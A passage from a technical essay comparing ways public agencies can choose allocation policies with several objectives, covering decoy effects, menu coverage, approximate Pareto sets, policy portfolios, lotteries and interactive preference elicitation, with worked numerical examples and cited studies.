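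Both approaches use adaptive questions, so both can go wrong if a person tires or reconsiders partway through. This is more likely in the search, which asks 40 questions, than in the menu choice, which asks seven. A menu decision made soon after the questions also needs the person's values to stay stable only briefly, whereas reused weights must remain right for as long as the agency relies on them.

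These experiments asked members of the public about patients. Answers about whole outcome profiles could be steadier, because they don't involve judging individuals, or less steady, because few people have thought about such profiles. Officials might also differ from the public.

### When adding an option changes the choice

A utility function values each policy separately, so the ranking of policies A and B cannot depend on which other policies are available. Economists call this assumption *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, experiments have contradicted it since the 1970s. In the best-known case, the *attraction effect*, adding an option clearly worse than A makes more people choose A over B.

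Suppose an agency adds D = (0.9, 0) to a menu with A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8). D has less survival than A and no more equal access, so nobody should choose it over A. This makes A easy to compare with D, but A is hard to compare with B. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) attributes the effect to this difference, arguing that people who face a hard comparison fall back on easier ones, which here favors A.

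The decoy effect also occurs outside shopping. *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997) applies the idea to public policies. Bateman, Munro and Poe (2008), in *Decoy Effects in Choice Experiments and Contingent Valuation*, found that a clearly worse option changed people's choices between goods with no market price. The effect also seems to hold in larger sets of options, where Marini and Paglieri (2025), in *Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces*, found that two decoys worked better than one but adding more weakened the effect. Other experiments have found weak or reversed effects, particularly when people already had strong preferences or did not notice that one option was worse than another.

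Experience may reduce the bias that decoy options cause. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* reports far less bias among frequent buyers in a large set of British wine purchases. Members of an allocation committee know their subject, but they choose a new policy much less often than a frequent buyer chooses a wine.

These effects are mainly a risk for people who look at a whole menu at once, such as the US kidney committee when it compares simulated results for several candidate policies, or an official who checks a recommended policy against two or three alternatives. Both elicitation methods show only two options per question. In the heart study, neither option could be better on every objective, so no question contained an obvious decoy.

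An agency can protect a committee from some context effects by removing every policy that is worse than another on some objective and better on none. Anyone who wants more of each objective loses nothing by this. Other context effects remain, because people also tend to favour middle options, and an extreme policy can make its neighbour look moderate.

Minimax regret can produce a similar reversal without any psychological effect. Suppose no one has answered a question yet and the candidates are P = (0.8, 0.4) and Q = (0.5, 0.8). P's largest regret is 0.4, for a person who cares only about equal access, and Q's is 0.3, for a person who cares only about survival, so the rule selects Q. If R = (1, 0) is added, Q's largest regret rises to 0.5, because a person who cares only about survival would prefer R. P's stays at 0.4 and R's is 0.8, so adding R switches the choice from Q to P.

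This reversal affects the housing method, which uses minimax regret. It becomes less likely as answers narrow the range of possible weights, and it cannot happen once the weights are known exactly. Max-min utility avoids the reversal because it scores each policy separately. A search that uses a single estimate of the weights also avoids it.

### Conditions for reusing weights

An agency can reuse learned weights for a new supply of donors, a new class of policies or a new menu if the objectives, their scales, the range of outcomes and people's values have not changed too much.

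Answers can be reused only if the objectives still measure the same things. Survival after one year and survival after three years are different objectives, even if a report gives them the same name. If the agency adds an objective, it doesn't need to start again. With a linear utility, the ratios between the old weights still hold, so the agency only has to estimate one new number. Five questions answered without error, each halving the number's possible range, would narrow that range to a thirty-second of its original width. Overlooking an important objective is a more serious problem, because the search will ignore it.

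A change of scale requires a change of weight. If the old scale for an objective had length L and the new one has length L′, the weight must become

w′ = w × L′/L,

after which all the weights can be rescaled to sum to one. If the heart study's life-years scale were half as long, for example, the weight of 0.37 would have to fall to 0.185 before rescaling. An agency that kept 0.37 would count each life year at twice the value people gave it.

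The range of outcomes matters because a weighted sum is only an approximation. Suppose a person's true utility never differs from the linear formula by more than β within some range. The formula may then overrate the chosen policy by β and underrate the best one by β, so the bound becomes

regret ≤ εD + η + 2β.

A β that is small for the profiles people compared may be large elsewhere, for example at the high waiting-list survival rates of the simulated heart policies. This is a practical concern because half of the people in the kidney interviews used thresholds or other non-linear rules. The remedy is to ask some questions within the range of the available policies, and more when that range moves.

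Finally, the people whose values count must still hold those values. An agency could test this easily by repeating a few old questions on which the old weights favor one option by a wide margin. Close calls would make a poor test because people often change those answers without changing their values. If people slip on wide-margin questions about 1% of the time, as they did on the uncontroversial kidney pairs, two or more of five answers would change by chance only about once in a thousand tests. An agency that saw this many changes should ask the person what had changed and learn the weights again. The test would miss small shifts in values, but those matter only when the leading policies are close.

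## How much of the feasible set each approach reaches

How much an agency loses when the best feasible policy is missing from its menu depends on people's weights. A menu's *coverage* can therefore be measured by the largest loss over all the preferences the agency wants to allow for:

loss(M) = max over w of [ max over x in F of w·x − max over x in M of w·x ],

where M is the menu and F is the feasible set. A smaller loss means better coverage. The measure assumes that the agency always picks the best item on the menu for each person, so it leaves out any harm from mistaken answers.

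### Coverage of the quarter disc

In the quarter disc, it is convenient to scale the weights to length one. The best feasible utility is then always 1, so the loss is also a percentage. The utility of a profile on the curved edge is the cosine of the angle between the profile and the weights. An agency with k policies does best to cut the edge into k equal arcs and place one policy in the middle of each. Nobody's weights are then more than an angle of π/(4k) from a policy, so

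loss = 1 − cos(π/(4k)).

The largest loss is 29% with one policy, 3.4% with three and 0.3% with ten. Doubling the number of policies cuts this loss to about a quarter.

The loss depends on where the policies are placed as well as how many there are. Three evenly placed policies are (0.966, 0.259), (0.707, 0.707) and (0.259, 0.966). The earlier menu of A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1) also has three policies, but a person with weights in the ratio 2 to 1 falls halfway between A and B and loses 10.6%.

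The agency can also narrow the preferences it has to serve by asking some questions before it finishes the menu. If it learns that survival gets between 50% and 80% of the total weight, three policies spread over that range bring the largest loss down to 0.4%.

### More objectives need many more policies

To keep the loss at 3.4%, every possible weight vector must have a policy within 15 degrees. With two objectives, one policy serves a third of the edge. With more objectives, the weights can vary in more directions, and the patch within 15 degrees of a policy is a rapidly shrinking share of the whole surface. Dividing the area of the surface by the area of one patch gives the smallest number of policies that could possibly be enough, if the feasible set is the part of the unit ball with no negative coordinates:

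| Objectives | Fewest policies for a largest loss of 3.4% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 78 |
| 10 | 1,409 |
| 17 | about 186,000 |

With three or more objectives, the true numbers are higher because round patches cannot cover the surface without overlapping. Halving the angle to improve accuracy doubles the number of policies needed for two objectives, but multiplies it by about 32 for six.

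This explains why Zilberstein and colleagues spread millions of profiles over the sphere for the second phase of their heart study. At their target accuracy, using the nearest profile loses at most 0.06%, and by the same calculation six objectives require at least about 1.7 million profiles. The number is large mostly because the target is so strict, and allowing a loss of 3.4% would require far fewer.

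The housing study, by contrast, had 25 policies for 17 attributes. If its feasible set were round, somebody would lose at least 10%, and probably much more. But the number of heart profiles and the number of housing policies measure different things, because the profiles only help to locate a person's weights, while the policies are options an agency could choose. The housing attributes also tend to move together. If they effectively varied in only three directions, 25 well-placed policies might keep the largest loss close to 1%.

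An agency could estimate the loss from its own menu by drawing new weights, running the optimiser for each draw and comparing the result with the best policy on the menu. This estimates typical losses more reliably than the worst loss, which may occur at weights the agency did not draw.

### Small sets that come close to every policy

In *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000) define an *approximate Pareto set* as a set of solutions that contains, for every feasible solution, one that is at least as good on every objective, up to a factor of 1 + ε. They prove that there is always such a set whose size grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/ε, but exponentially with the number of objectives.

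The proof uses a grid. Suppose every result lies between 0.1 and 1, and the agency will accept a shortfall of a factor of 1.1. The agency can cover the range of the first objective with 25 steps, each rising by a factor of 1.1. With two objectives, it keeps the policy with the best second result in each step. That policy is at least as good as any other in its step on the second objective and within a factor of 1.1 on the first, so 25 policies are enough. With d objectives, the agency makes a grid of the first d − 1 and keeps the policy in each cell that does best on the last objective. This takes up to 25^(d−1) policies, or almost 10 million for six objectives. Many cells may be empty, so a real problem could need far fewer.

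An approximate Pareto set gives a stronger guarantee than the coverage measure because it doesn't depend on linear utility. In the example, a person gets at least 91% of the best achievable utility whether they use any non-negative weights or judge a policy only by its worst result. The guarantee is less useful to a person with a strict minimum standard, since a policy that falls 9% short may be worth nothing to them.

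Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also show how to construct such a set when the objectives are linear and the feasible set is convex, meaning that any blend of two feasible solutions is also feasible. Their method runs an ordinary optimiser on a grid of whole-number weights. In the simplest case, where no result is more than twice another, the weights for d objectives run from 0 to 4d²/ε. This is practical for two or three objectives, but six objectives with ε = 0.1 would require trying about 9 × 10¹⁸ combinations of weights.

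Existence proofs of this kind can still leave a committee with far too many policies. In *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems*, Diakonikolas and Yannakakis (2008) point out that the set should be as small as possible, because people usually examine each option closely and may consider factors that no formula includes. For many problems with two objectives, including finding routes that are both short and cheap, they give an efficient algorithm that produces a set at most twice the smallest possible size.

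An agency that has time to vet only ten policies needs the ten that give the best coverage. With two objectives, a computer can efficiently get as close as desired to the best possible coverage for a given number of policies. Diakonikolas and Yannakakis show that with three objectives, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error factor within any fixed multiple of the best, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. So an agency facing an allocation problem with six or more objectives will probably have to rely on a menu that seems to work well in tests.

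### Portfolios for a family of preferences

A small menu can do much better if the preferences it has to serve are limited in kind. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, studied policies that affect several groups, where the agency cares about fairness but has not decided how much. They represent its possible views by the *p-mean* of the groups' results x₁ to x_N:

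f(x, p) = ((x₁^p + … + x_N^p)/N)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, worse-off groups count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, only the worst-off group counts. At p = 0 the formula is replaced by its limit, the geometric mean. A *portfolio* is a set of policies that contains, for every p from minus infinity to 1, a policy that achieves at least a share α of the best possible welfare.

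Kim and colleagues prove that a portfolio needs at most on the order of

ln κ / ln(1/α)

policies, where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. With κ = 10 and α = 0.9, this is about 22, before a constant factor. The number of groups does not appear in the formula at all.

The proof works because the p-mean of any fixed set of results rises with p, so the best achievable welfare also rises, but by a total factor of at most κ. A policy that is optimal at one value of p stays good enough until the best achievable welfare has risen by a factor of 1/α, which can happen only a limited number of times. The algorithm starts at a very low p, finds how far p can rise while the optimal policy stays good enough, and adds the next policy from that point.

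The researchers tested this on a simulated taxi service, a simulated relief effort for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and a health programme in India. In the health programme, the non-profit organisation ARMMAN sends weekly voice messages to mothers, and health workers can phone only some of them. In all three tests, ten policies or fewer achieved at least 99% of the best welfare at every p. The disaster test shows how much the choice of policies matters:

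| Policies | Portfolio algorithm | Optimal policies for random values of p | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.647 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.568 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.892 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.627 |

Each figure is the share of the best possible welfare that an approach achieves at the value of p where it does worst. Adding policies optimised for random values of p stopped raising this share after the second policy, because the draws kept missing the same part of the range. The housing menu was also based on random draws, though of weights rather than p, so it may have similar gaps.

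In each experiment, the researchers chose from a finite collection of policies they had already trained, and they measured coverage against that collection. An approach can therefore score 1.000 even if a better policy exists outside the collection.

The portfolios can be small because only p varies. Every p-mean treats the groups alike, so the portfolio offers no guarantee for someone who thinks one group should have priority. If every combination of weights is allowed, the number of objectives becomes a problem again. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) proves limits on portfolio size for weighted sums. In one of its examples, with three objectives that never differ by more than a factor of two, the limit grows like (1/ε)² times a logarithmic factor. At ε = 0.1 that is about 530 policies, ignoring constants.

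A portfolio also takes a lot of computing. For five policies in the disaster test, the algorithm of Kim and colleagues solved 62 optimisation problems. A quicker version solved five, but its coverage was 0.921. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the computing for language models, where the portfolio must serve every set of weights on the objectives. The method keeps an upper limit on what the best policy for each set of weights could achieve, then trains a new policy for weights where the existing ones may fall too far short. Policy search needs only one final optimisation, because the questions about preferences come before it. An agency that wants a portfolio with a coverage guarantee therefore still has to build an optimiser, and may have to run it far more often than it would for policy search.

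### Policies that no weights select

A search with linear weights can miss good policies too. Suppose the only feasible profiles are (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1). All three are on the Pareto front. If the weights are w₁ and 1 − w₁, the middle policy has a utility of 0.45 whatever w₁ is, while the better of the outer two has a utility of at least 0.5. A linear utility function therefore never ranks the middle policy first, however many questions the agency asks.

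Yet some people would want the middle policy. Suppose a person gives a weight of 0.8 to whichever objective has the lower result and 0.2 to the other. This is a *generalised Gini* welfare function, which economists use to favour the worse-off. The middle policy is worth 0.45 to this person, and each outer policy is worth 0.2.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses the term *convex coverage set* for the profiles that are best for at least one set of weights. In the quarter disc, this set is the whole front because the edge curves outwards. The middle policy here sits in a dent and would need to score above 0.5 on both objectives to join the set. Dents are common when an agency must choose among separate rules that it cannot blend.

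A menu can include the middle policy, and a committee that looks at all three profiles can choose it. But the method of Vayanos and colleagues would select it only while the weights were uncertain. Before any questions are asked, the middle policy has the highest guaranteed utility and the smallest worst-case regret. Once the weights are known exactly, one of the outer policies always has the highest utility. They also optimised every candidate on the housing menu for linear weights, so among trees of a given depth, the menu could not include a policy in a dent.

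Learning the objective from comparisons can narrow the search further. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a computer improves a policy by trial and error. The computer learns the reward from people's comparisons. With two objectives, the resulting policies are guaranteed to be approximately Pareto optimal. With three, the guarantee depends on how far the chosen weights are from equal weights. But the policies don't cover the whole Pareto front, because the computer can explore only some of the weights with the learned reward.

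### Lotteries and when averages mislead

But in the example with three policies, the agency could toss a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average profile would be (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.45, 0.45) on both objectives, so someone who judges policies by average results has no reason to want the middle one. *How good is the Chord algorithm?* (2013) uses this idea in a measure of approximation that counts blends of the chosen solutions. By that measure, the two outer policies cover all three.

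Siddique and colleagues similarly argue that, for a class of welfare functions that includes the generalised Gini, fair policies stay in the convex coverage set. This holds only if policies can be blended. When only the three separate policies are available, the middle one scores highest on the Gini function, and it is outside the set. Siddique and colleagues also show that randomised policies can be fairer than deterministic ones.

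Even when lotteries are allowed, the agency can't use linear weights to choose one. At equal weights, both outer policies and every lottery between them have a utility of 0.5. At any other weights, one of the outer policies has the highest utility. The person with the Gini function prefers an even coin toss between the two, which the optimiser can find only if it is given that function.

The lottery also works only if the average outcome is what matters. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the utility of the average outcome from the average utility of individual outcomes. The two are equal for linear utilities but can differ for others. A company that processes thousands of videos can reasonably judge its system by average speed and power use, but a patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about how it might turn out that one time.

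For the person with the Gini function, the average profile of the coin toss is worth 0.5, more than the middle policy's 0.45. But if the agency tosses the coin once and keeps the winning policy for ten years, the result is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), each worth only 0.2, so the middle policy is much better. If the agency instead tosses a coin for every case, the yearly totals could come close to the average, although the two policies might interfere with each other by leaving different people on the waiting list.

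Mertens and colleagues give an example in which the right averaging period is unclear. Three workers share three tasks, and each worker's daily dose of a toxic substance depends on the task and the worker's skill. If they rotate evenly, the worker with a skill level of 0.6 receives an average dose of 14 a day, ignoring random variation. In the model, harm from a single day's exposure rises most steeply at a dose of 25. The worker's average is well below this, but the dose on the most toxic task is 28. Long-term exposure matters too, so a schedule has to be judged over both single days and the long term.

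A waiting-list survival rate already averages over many patients, so drawing lots for each case does little harm to that objective. The argument for lotteries is weaker when one draw decides what happens to everyone for years, or when people object to very uneven results along the way.

### The policy class sets an outer limit

A search can only return a policy from the class its designers gave it. The utility it loses has two parts:

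(best policy of any kind − best policy in the class) + (best policy in the class − policy found).

Better answers and a better optimiser reduce only the second part. Suppose the class in the quarter disc contains no policy with a survival result above 0.6. A perfect search for a person with weights (0.7, 0.3) returns B = (0.6, 0.8), which is worth 0.66. A menu that included A = (1, 0) would have given this person 0.70.

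Vayanos and colleagues say the first step in designing a housing policy is to agree on one or more policy classes. Their decision trees have at most three levels, so they can sort people into no more than eight groups, whatever the weights. Each group has a fixed probability of receiving each kind of help, so the policies already include lotteries between individuals.

The heart policy is more flexible but is also limited, because its neural network takes only 11 inputs. Two patients with the same predicted gain and the same 11 inputs get the same score, even if an official thinks other differences between them should count.

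A menu can have the advantage here because its policies don't have to come from one class. An agency could list the current tiers, a points system, a small decision tree and a neural network together, as long as it can estimate the outcomes of each. It could also include a rule that a doctor wrote by hand, which an optimiser restricted to trees would never produce.

### Who controls the options

The person who writes the menu can influence the result without lying about any policy or ignoring anyone's answers. Suppose people give survival and equal access a weight of 0.5 each, so the best profile in the quarter disc is (0.707, 0.707). An official who favours survival could offer them (0.966, 0.259) and (0, 1), which are worth 0.61 and 0.50, so people would choose the first. An official who favours equal access could offer (1, 0) and (0.259, 0.966), and people would choose the second. People's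 values are the same in both cases and every option is on the Pareto front, but the two officials get nearly opposite policies.

The coverage measure would expose this, but more careful questions wouldn't, since in each case people do prefer the policy they chose. Either menu leaves somebody with a loss of 21%, while two evenly placed policies would keep the largest loss below 8%. An agency could therefore publish its menu's estimated coverage, or let patients' groups and other outsiders nominate policies.

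A search over the whole disc would find (0.707, 0.707) and take this power away from both officials. But somebody still has to choose the objectives, and that choice can also decide the outcome. In the heart study, the optimised policy beats the greedy one only because of the two access objectives. If the designers had left out both and kept the mean weights on life years, survival, transplant rates and travel in the same proportions, the greedy policy would have led by 0.003.

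Definitions also affect which policy a search finds. Zilberstein and colleagues count a patient as socio-economically disadvantaged if the patient's community scores 80 or more on an index of economic distress. With a different cut-off, the search would try to help a different group under the same name. The designers' choice of policy class can also shape the result. A one-level decision tree can divide people by age or by health but not both, so it cannot give priority to people who are both old and ill.

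These choices are harder for an outsider to challenge than a menu that leaves out a policy. A patients' group that thinks a menu is unfair can propose another policy and ask the agency to score it too. To show that a search would have produced a different policy with another objective or a wider policy class, the group would have to rerun the search, which requires the agency's records, its simulator and people who know how to use them.

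## Methods that alternate between asking and searching

A menu may leave out the best policy, and a search cannot show anyone a policy until the questions are over. An agency can reduce both problems by going back and forth between the two:

1. It asks a person to compare a few policies it already has.
2. It discards the utility functions that conflict with the answers.
3. It searches for the policy with the smallest possible regret under the utility functions that remain.
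4. It shows the person the new policy beside an old one, and repeats the steps until the largest possible regret is small enough.

The third step measures regret against every policy the search could find. In each round, the computer therefore has to search for both the new policy and the rival policies against which its regret is largest.

### Three rounds on the quarter disc

Suppose an agency starts with A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8), and wants a regret of no more than 0.01. The person has weights of (0.7, 0.3) and makes no errors. They prefer A to B, so w₁ is at least two-thirds. A could still have a regret of 0.079, so the computer searches the disc and finds (0.977, 0.213), which has a regret of at most 0.023 for any weights in that range. The next rounds go as follows:

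| Round | Question | Range of w₁ after the answer | Policy the search finds | Largest possible regret | Regret for this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B? | 0.667 to 1 | (0.977, 0.213) | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| 2 | A or (0.977, 0.213)? | 0.667 to 0.903 | (0.962, 0.273) | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| 3 | (0.977, 0.213) or (0.962, 0.273)? | 0.667 to 0.799 | (0.939, 0.345) | 0.005 | 0.001 |

How much the agency learns depends on which old policy it compares with the new one. It would have learned nothing from comparing the new policy, (0.977, 0.213), with B, because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers the new policy to B.

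The loop leaves a range of about 0.13, compared with 0.156 after three questions about hypothetical profiles in the earlier example. The gain is small because the Pareto front is the same curve that the hypothetical profiles came from. The gain should be larger when the achievable policies are bunched together. In the heart study, for example, the first search would have moved the questions towards the narrow range of waiting-list survival rates that the simulated policies achieved.

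### Asking while the search is still running

An agency can ask questions during a search, as in the method Benabbou and Perny present in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*. They study sequences of decisions with chance events in between, such as choosing a treatment, seeing whether it works and choosing again. A decision tree shows all the possible sequences, and a policy specifies the choice to make at each decision point it might reach. With nine decisions in a row, two options each time and two possible events after each choice, there are 2⁵¹¹ policies, a number with 154 digits.

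The method assumes that the probabilities are known and that the person maximises expected utility. Each sequence ends in a single measured outcome, such as profit or time, so the unknown is the curve that converts this outcome into utility. Benabbou and Perny model the curve as a weighted sum of a few fixed increasing curves, with unknown weights. The resulting curve can flatten out at higher values, but each answer still places a linear constraint on the weights.

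*Backward induction* solves such a tree by working from the last decisions back to the first. Without information about the person's utility, the computer has to carry back every partial plan that might be best for someone, and the number of plans can become very large. To avoid this, Benabbou and Perny have the computer ask questions at each decision point until the largest possible regret there is at most δ/η, where δ is the total loss the person will accept and η is the largest number of decisions on any path. The computer then keeps one plan, discards the rest and moves back a step. The losses along any path add up to at most δ.

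The person compares a certain outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. They never see these plans, because each has many possible outcomes, which would make two plans hard to compare. If outcomes run from 0 to 20, the person might choose between 5 for certain and an even chance of 20 or 0. If the utility of 0 is zero and the utility of 20 is one, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so someone who prefers it gives 5 a utility of at most 0.5. The computer picks odds that halve the range of possible utilities for one outcome, so a tree with n nodes needs at most n⌈log₂(2n/δ)⌉ questions.

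Benabbou and Perny compared this with listing every policy that could be optimal and asking questions afterwards. These are averages over 30 random trees with δ = 0.1:

| Depth of tree | Time when asking during the search | Questions | Time when listing first | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.15 seconds | 12.1 | 0.90 seconds | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.39 seconds | 16.4 | 11.9 seconds | 8.6 |
| 12 | 1.2 seconds | 19.7 | 726 seconds | 9.4 |
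| 18 | 65 seconds | 23.0 | unfinished after 5 hours | – |

At depth 12, asking during the search was 600 times faster than listing the policies first, but it took twice as many questions. It needs more questions because the computer has to settle choices at decision points that the final policy may never reach, and each to a stricter standard than δ. Listing first would be better when the tree is small and the official has little time to answer questions.

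The proven limit for a tree of depth 18 is about 12.6 million questions, which is too loose to predict the 23 that the method actually needed. The method needed so few because the curve has only a few unknown weights, and an answer about one outcome also restricts the others. But the simulated people answered without errors. A wrong answer could make the computer discard the best plan early, and no later step would recover it.

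### Finding policies that make good questions

A computer can also search for policies solely to learn a person's weights from how they compare them. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) does this for a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each next situation after each action. The paper assumes that the model is known, that utility is linear in k objectives, and that people correctly choose the better of two policies when their utilities differ by more than ε and otherwise say they can't tell them apart.

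The computer first finds the best policy for each objective separately. The person picks the one they like most, and it becomes the benchmark. The computer then looks for policies whose profiles differ from the benchmark, and from each other, in as many independent directions as possible. Finally, it measures how much each of these new policies is worth relative to the benchmark.

A plain comparison shows which policy is better but not by how much, so Shao and colleagues add a "do nothing" policy that scores zero on every objective. In the quarter disc, the person with weights (0.7, 0.3) prefers A to C = (0, 1), which makes A the benchmark. The computer then asks whether they would rather have C or a lottery that uses A with probability p and otherwise does nothing:

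| p | Utility of the lottery | Utility of C | Answer if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.300 | Lottery |
| 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.300 | C |
| 0.375 | 0.263 | 0.300 | C |
| 0.4375 | 0.306 | 0.300 | Can't tell |

C is therefore worth about 0.4375 times as much as A, which gives weights of (0.696, 0.304). A search with these weights finds (0.916, 0.401), almost exactly the best profile for this person. Finding it took five questions, including the first one about A and C.

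In general, the number of questions grows like k log(k/ε). The method runs a search, asks a round of questions, then runs another search, so the agency needs only one session with each person. The agency can also prepare most of the session in advance, because the policies used in the questions depend on the person only through the benchmark, and there are at most k possible benchmarks however many people take part.

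The guarantee on the final policy is much weaker than the one on the number of questions. The bound on regret shrinks only with the cube root of ε, so halving the bound requires people to notice differences an eighth as large. In the basic version, the bound also grows exponentially with the number of independent directions. A second version avoids this exponential growth, but someone has to set a threshold for ignoring directions in which the policies barely differ.

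The "do nothing" policy is a bigger obstacle for an allocation agency than for the person in Shao and colleagues' example, who could dilute a cup with water while looking for their ideal coffee. A transplant committee would have to compare a real policy with a lottery that might leave every donor heart unused. Few members would treat that as an ordinary trade-off, and their answers might reflect their horror of the lottery more than their weights.

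Shao and colleagues also show how to describe a policy with at most k + 1 possible courses of events, which are easier to read than its full list of situations and actions. Each course of events has a weight, and their weighted average is exactly the policy's profile. Random examples would be easier to produce, but they could miss a rare event such as a car crash, which may be the one thing a person cares about.

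In their example, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. The example is easy to understand, but it shows a weakness of the linear model. Driving takes 54 minutes on average, so a linear utility for travel time favours it. Many people would still take the subway to be sure of catching their flight. Unless the worst-case time is a separate objective, the computer would attribute that choice to something else, such as a dislike of traffic.

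### Asking about what seems achievable

The methods so far assume that a computer can predict what any policy would do, but sometimes the only way to find out is to run an experiment that takes weeks. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that tests changes to a website on some of its users. The company can run only a few of these tests, and it doesn't know in advance which combinations of results are achievable.

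Their method uses two statistical models, one predicting the outcomes of each design and one predicting the person's utility for each outcome profile. Both are *Gaussian processes*, which give an estimate and a measure of uncertainty at every point and can represent curved utilities. The company runs a batch of experiments, asks the person to compare outcome profiles, uses both models to choose the next batch, and repeats. At the end, the person sees the results of every experiment and picks their favourite design, rather than leaving the final choice to the utility model.

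To choose a question, the computer looks for the pair of profiles (y₁, y₂) with the highest value of

E[max{g(y₁), g(y₂)}],

where g is the uncertain utility function and E is the average over what is still possible. Suppose an agency with the menu of A, B and C thinks that weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) are equally likely. If it asks nothing, its best choice is B, which is worth 0.70 on average. If it shows A and B, the person picks A under the first weights, for a utility of 0.70, and B under the second, for 0.74. The average is 0.72, so the question is worth 0.02. The other two pairs both give 0.70 and are worth nothing.

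Lin and colleagues prove that, when people make no errors, the pair that maximises this formula also most improves the expected utility of the next recommendation. That improvement is what an agency cares about, but it is much slower to compute. When people do make errors, the question chosen this way falls short of the best error-free value by at most 0.43λ, where λ measures the noise in the answers. Both results apply only to planning one question ahead.

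For each question, the computer also draws one plausible version of the outcome model and asks only about profiles that would be achievable if that version were true. As experimental results come in, the plausible versions become more alike and the questions concentrate on profiles that designs can achieve. When Lin and colleagues applied the same formula to a box containing every conceivable profile, the computer asked about profiles that no design could achieve, and its estimate of the best design got worse. In their tests, which had 3 to 9 outcomes and simulated people who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking about plausibly achievable profiles did at least as well as every alternative.

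### Preparing the options before the person arrives

When a method alternates between asking and searching, the person may have to wait for the search between questions. This is a serious problem in *combinatorial optimisation*, where a policy combines many choices, such as which stops a delivery van makes and in what order. An established method runs an optimiser twice to produce each question. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, found that this took 52 seconds per question for routes with 20 possible stops and exceeded their five-minute limit for routes with 100.

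They instead generate 10,000 random solutions beforehand and choose all the questions from this pool. Choosing a question then takes 0.05 seconds, even with 100 stops. Generating the pool for that problem takes less than 20 minutes, but the user doesn't have to wait for it. At the end, the optimiser runs once more with the learned weights to find a solution, which may be outside the pool.

Some solutions in the pool violate a constraint of the problem, such as a route that collects less than the required amount. People can still say which of two such routes they prefer. Including these solutions had a small effect on the result. In a test on choosing computer parts, average regret was 2.2% of the best utility with this pool and 1.9% with a pool of valid solutions, which took 30 times as long to generate.

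On routes with ten stops, the method brought average regret below 10% after 20 questions, while the established method needed 66. Average regret ended at 0.5%, compared with 2.7% for the established method. The two routes in a question need to differ, so Defresne and colleagues sort the pool into groups with similar results and take the two routes from different groups. Without this step, both routes came from the same group in 98% of the questions, and regret rose from 0.5% to 13.5%.

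The study again used simulated people, although their answers included errors and ties. The weights were learned from questions about 50 routing problems and tested on ten new ones, so the study did test reuse, at least across problems of the same kind. The prepared pool served as the query set, and a policy search produced the final choice.

### Whether going back to people helps

If an agency prepares everything in advance, it may not need more than one round. Two studies tested this directly and reached different answers.

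Lin and colleagues compared three rounds of 25 questions, with experiments in between, against a single block of 75 questions after the first batch of experiments. The final results did not differ significantly for any of their methods that model outcomes and preferences separately. Much of the benefit of alternating therefore seems to come from asking questions after the first experiments have shown what is achievable, and going back to the person twice more added little. With only 30 simulated runs for each setting, the comparison could have missed small differences.

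*Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, by Milani, Zhang and colleagues, presents PASTEL, an algorithm that searches for policies in the form of readable decision trees. PASTEL describes each tree by four attributes, including its performance, depth and number of leaves, and learns a linear weight for each. After each answer, an evolutionary algorithm creates new trees for the current weights by swapping branches between good trees and making random changes. PASTEL then removes any tree that another beats on every measure and picks the next question from the rest. The paper's results depend on the task.

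Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on two small simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving around potholes. They also tested a version that only chose among the initial trees, and one that asked all its questions about the initial trees and then searched. A score of 1 means the best tree they could find for that simulated person:

| Method | Pothole driving | Pole balancing |
|---|---|---|
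| Alternating | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Choosing among the initial trees | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| Asking first, then searching | 0.716 | 0.986 |

For pole balancing, the initial trees were varied enough for the computer to learn the person's weights, so one search at the end did as well as alternating. For pothole driving, asking first and then searching did far worse than never searching. According to Milani and colleagues, the initial trees covered the good part of the range poorly, and the person compared only weak policies.

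This study is a rare direct comparison of choosing from a menu, searching for a new policy, and alternating between asking and searching. It shows that weights good enough for choosing from a menu can lead a search to a poor policy. Alternating corrects this because the person can compare the new policies and reject them. The study used only two toy tasks and four attributes, so it cannot show how often the problem occurs in real allocation problems. An agency could test for it with little effort by showing people the search result beside the best policy on its original list. If they prefer the original policy, the agency could ask them more questions.

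### Loops that leave the final choice open

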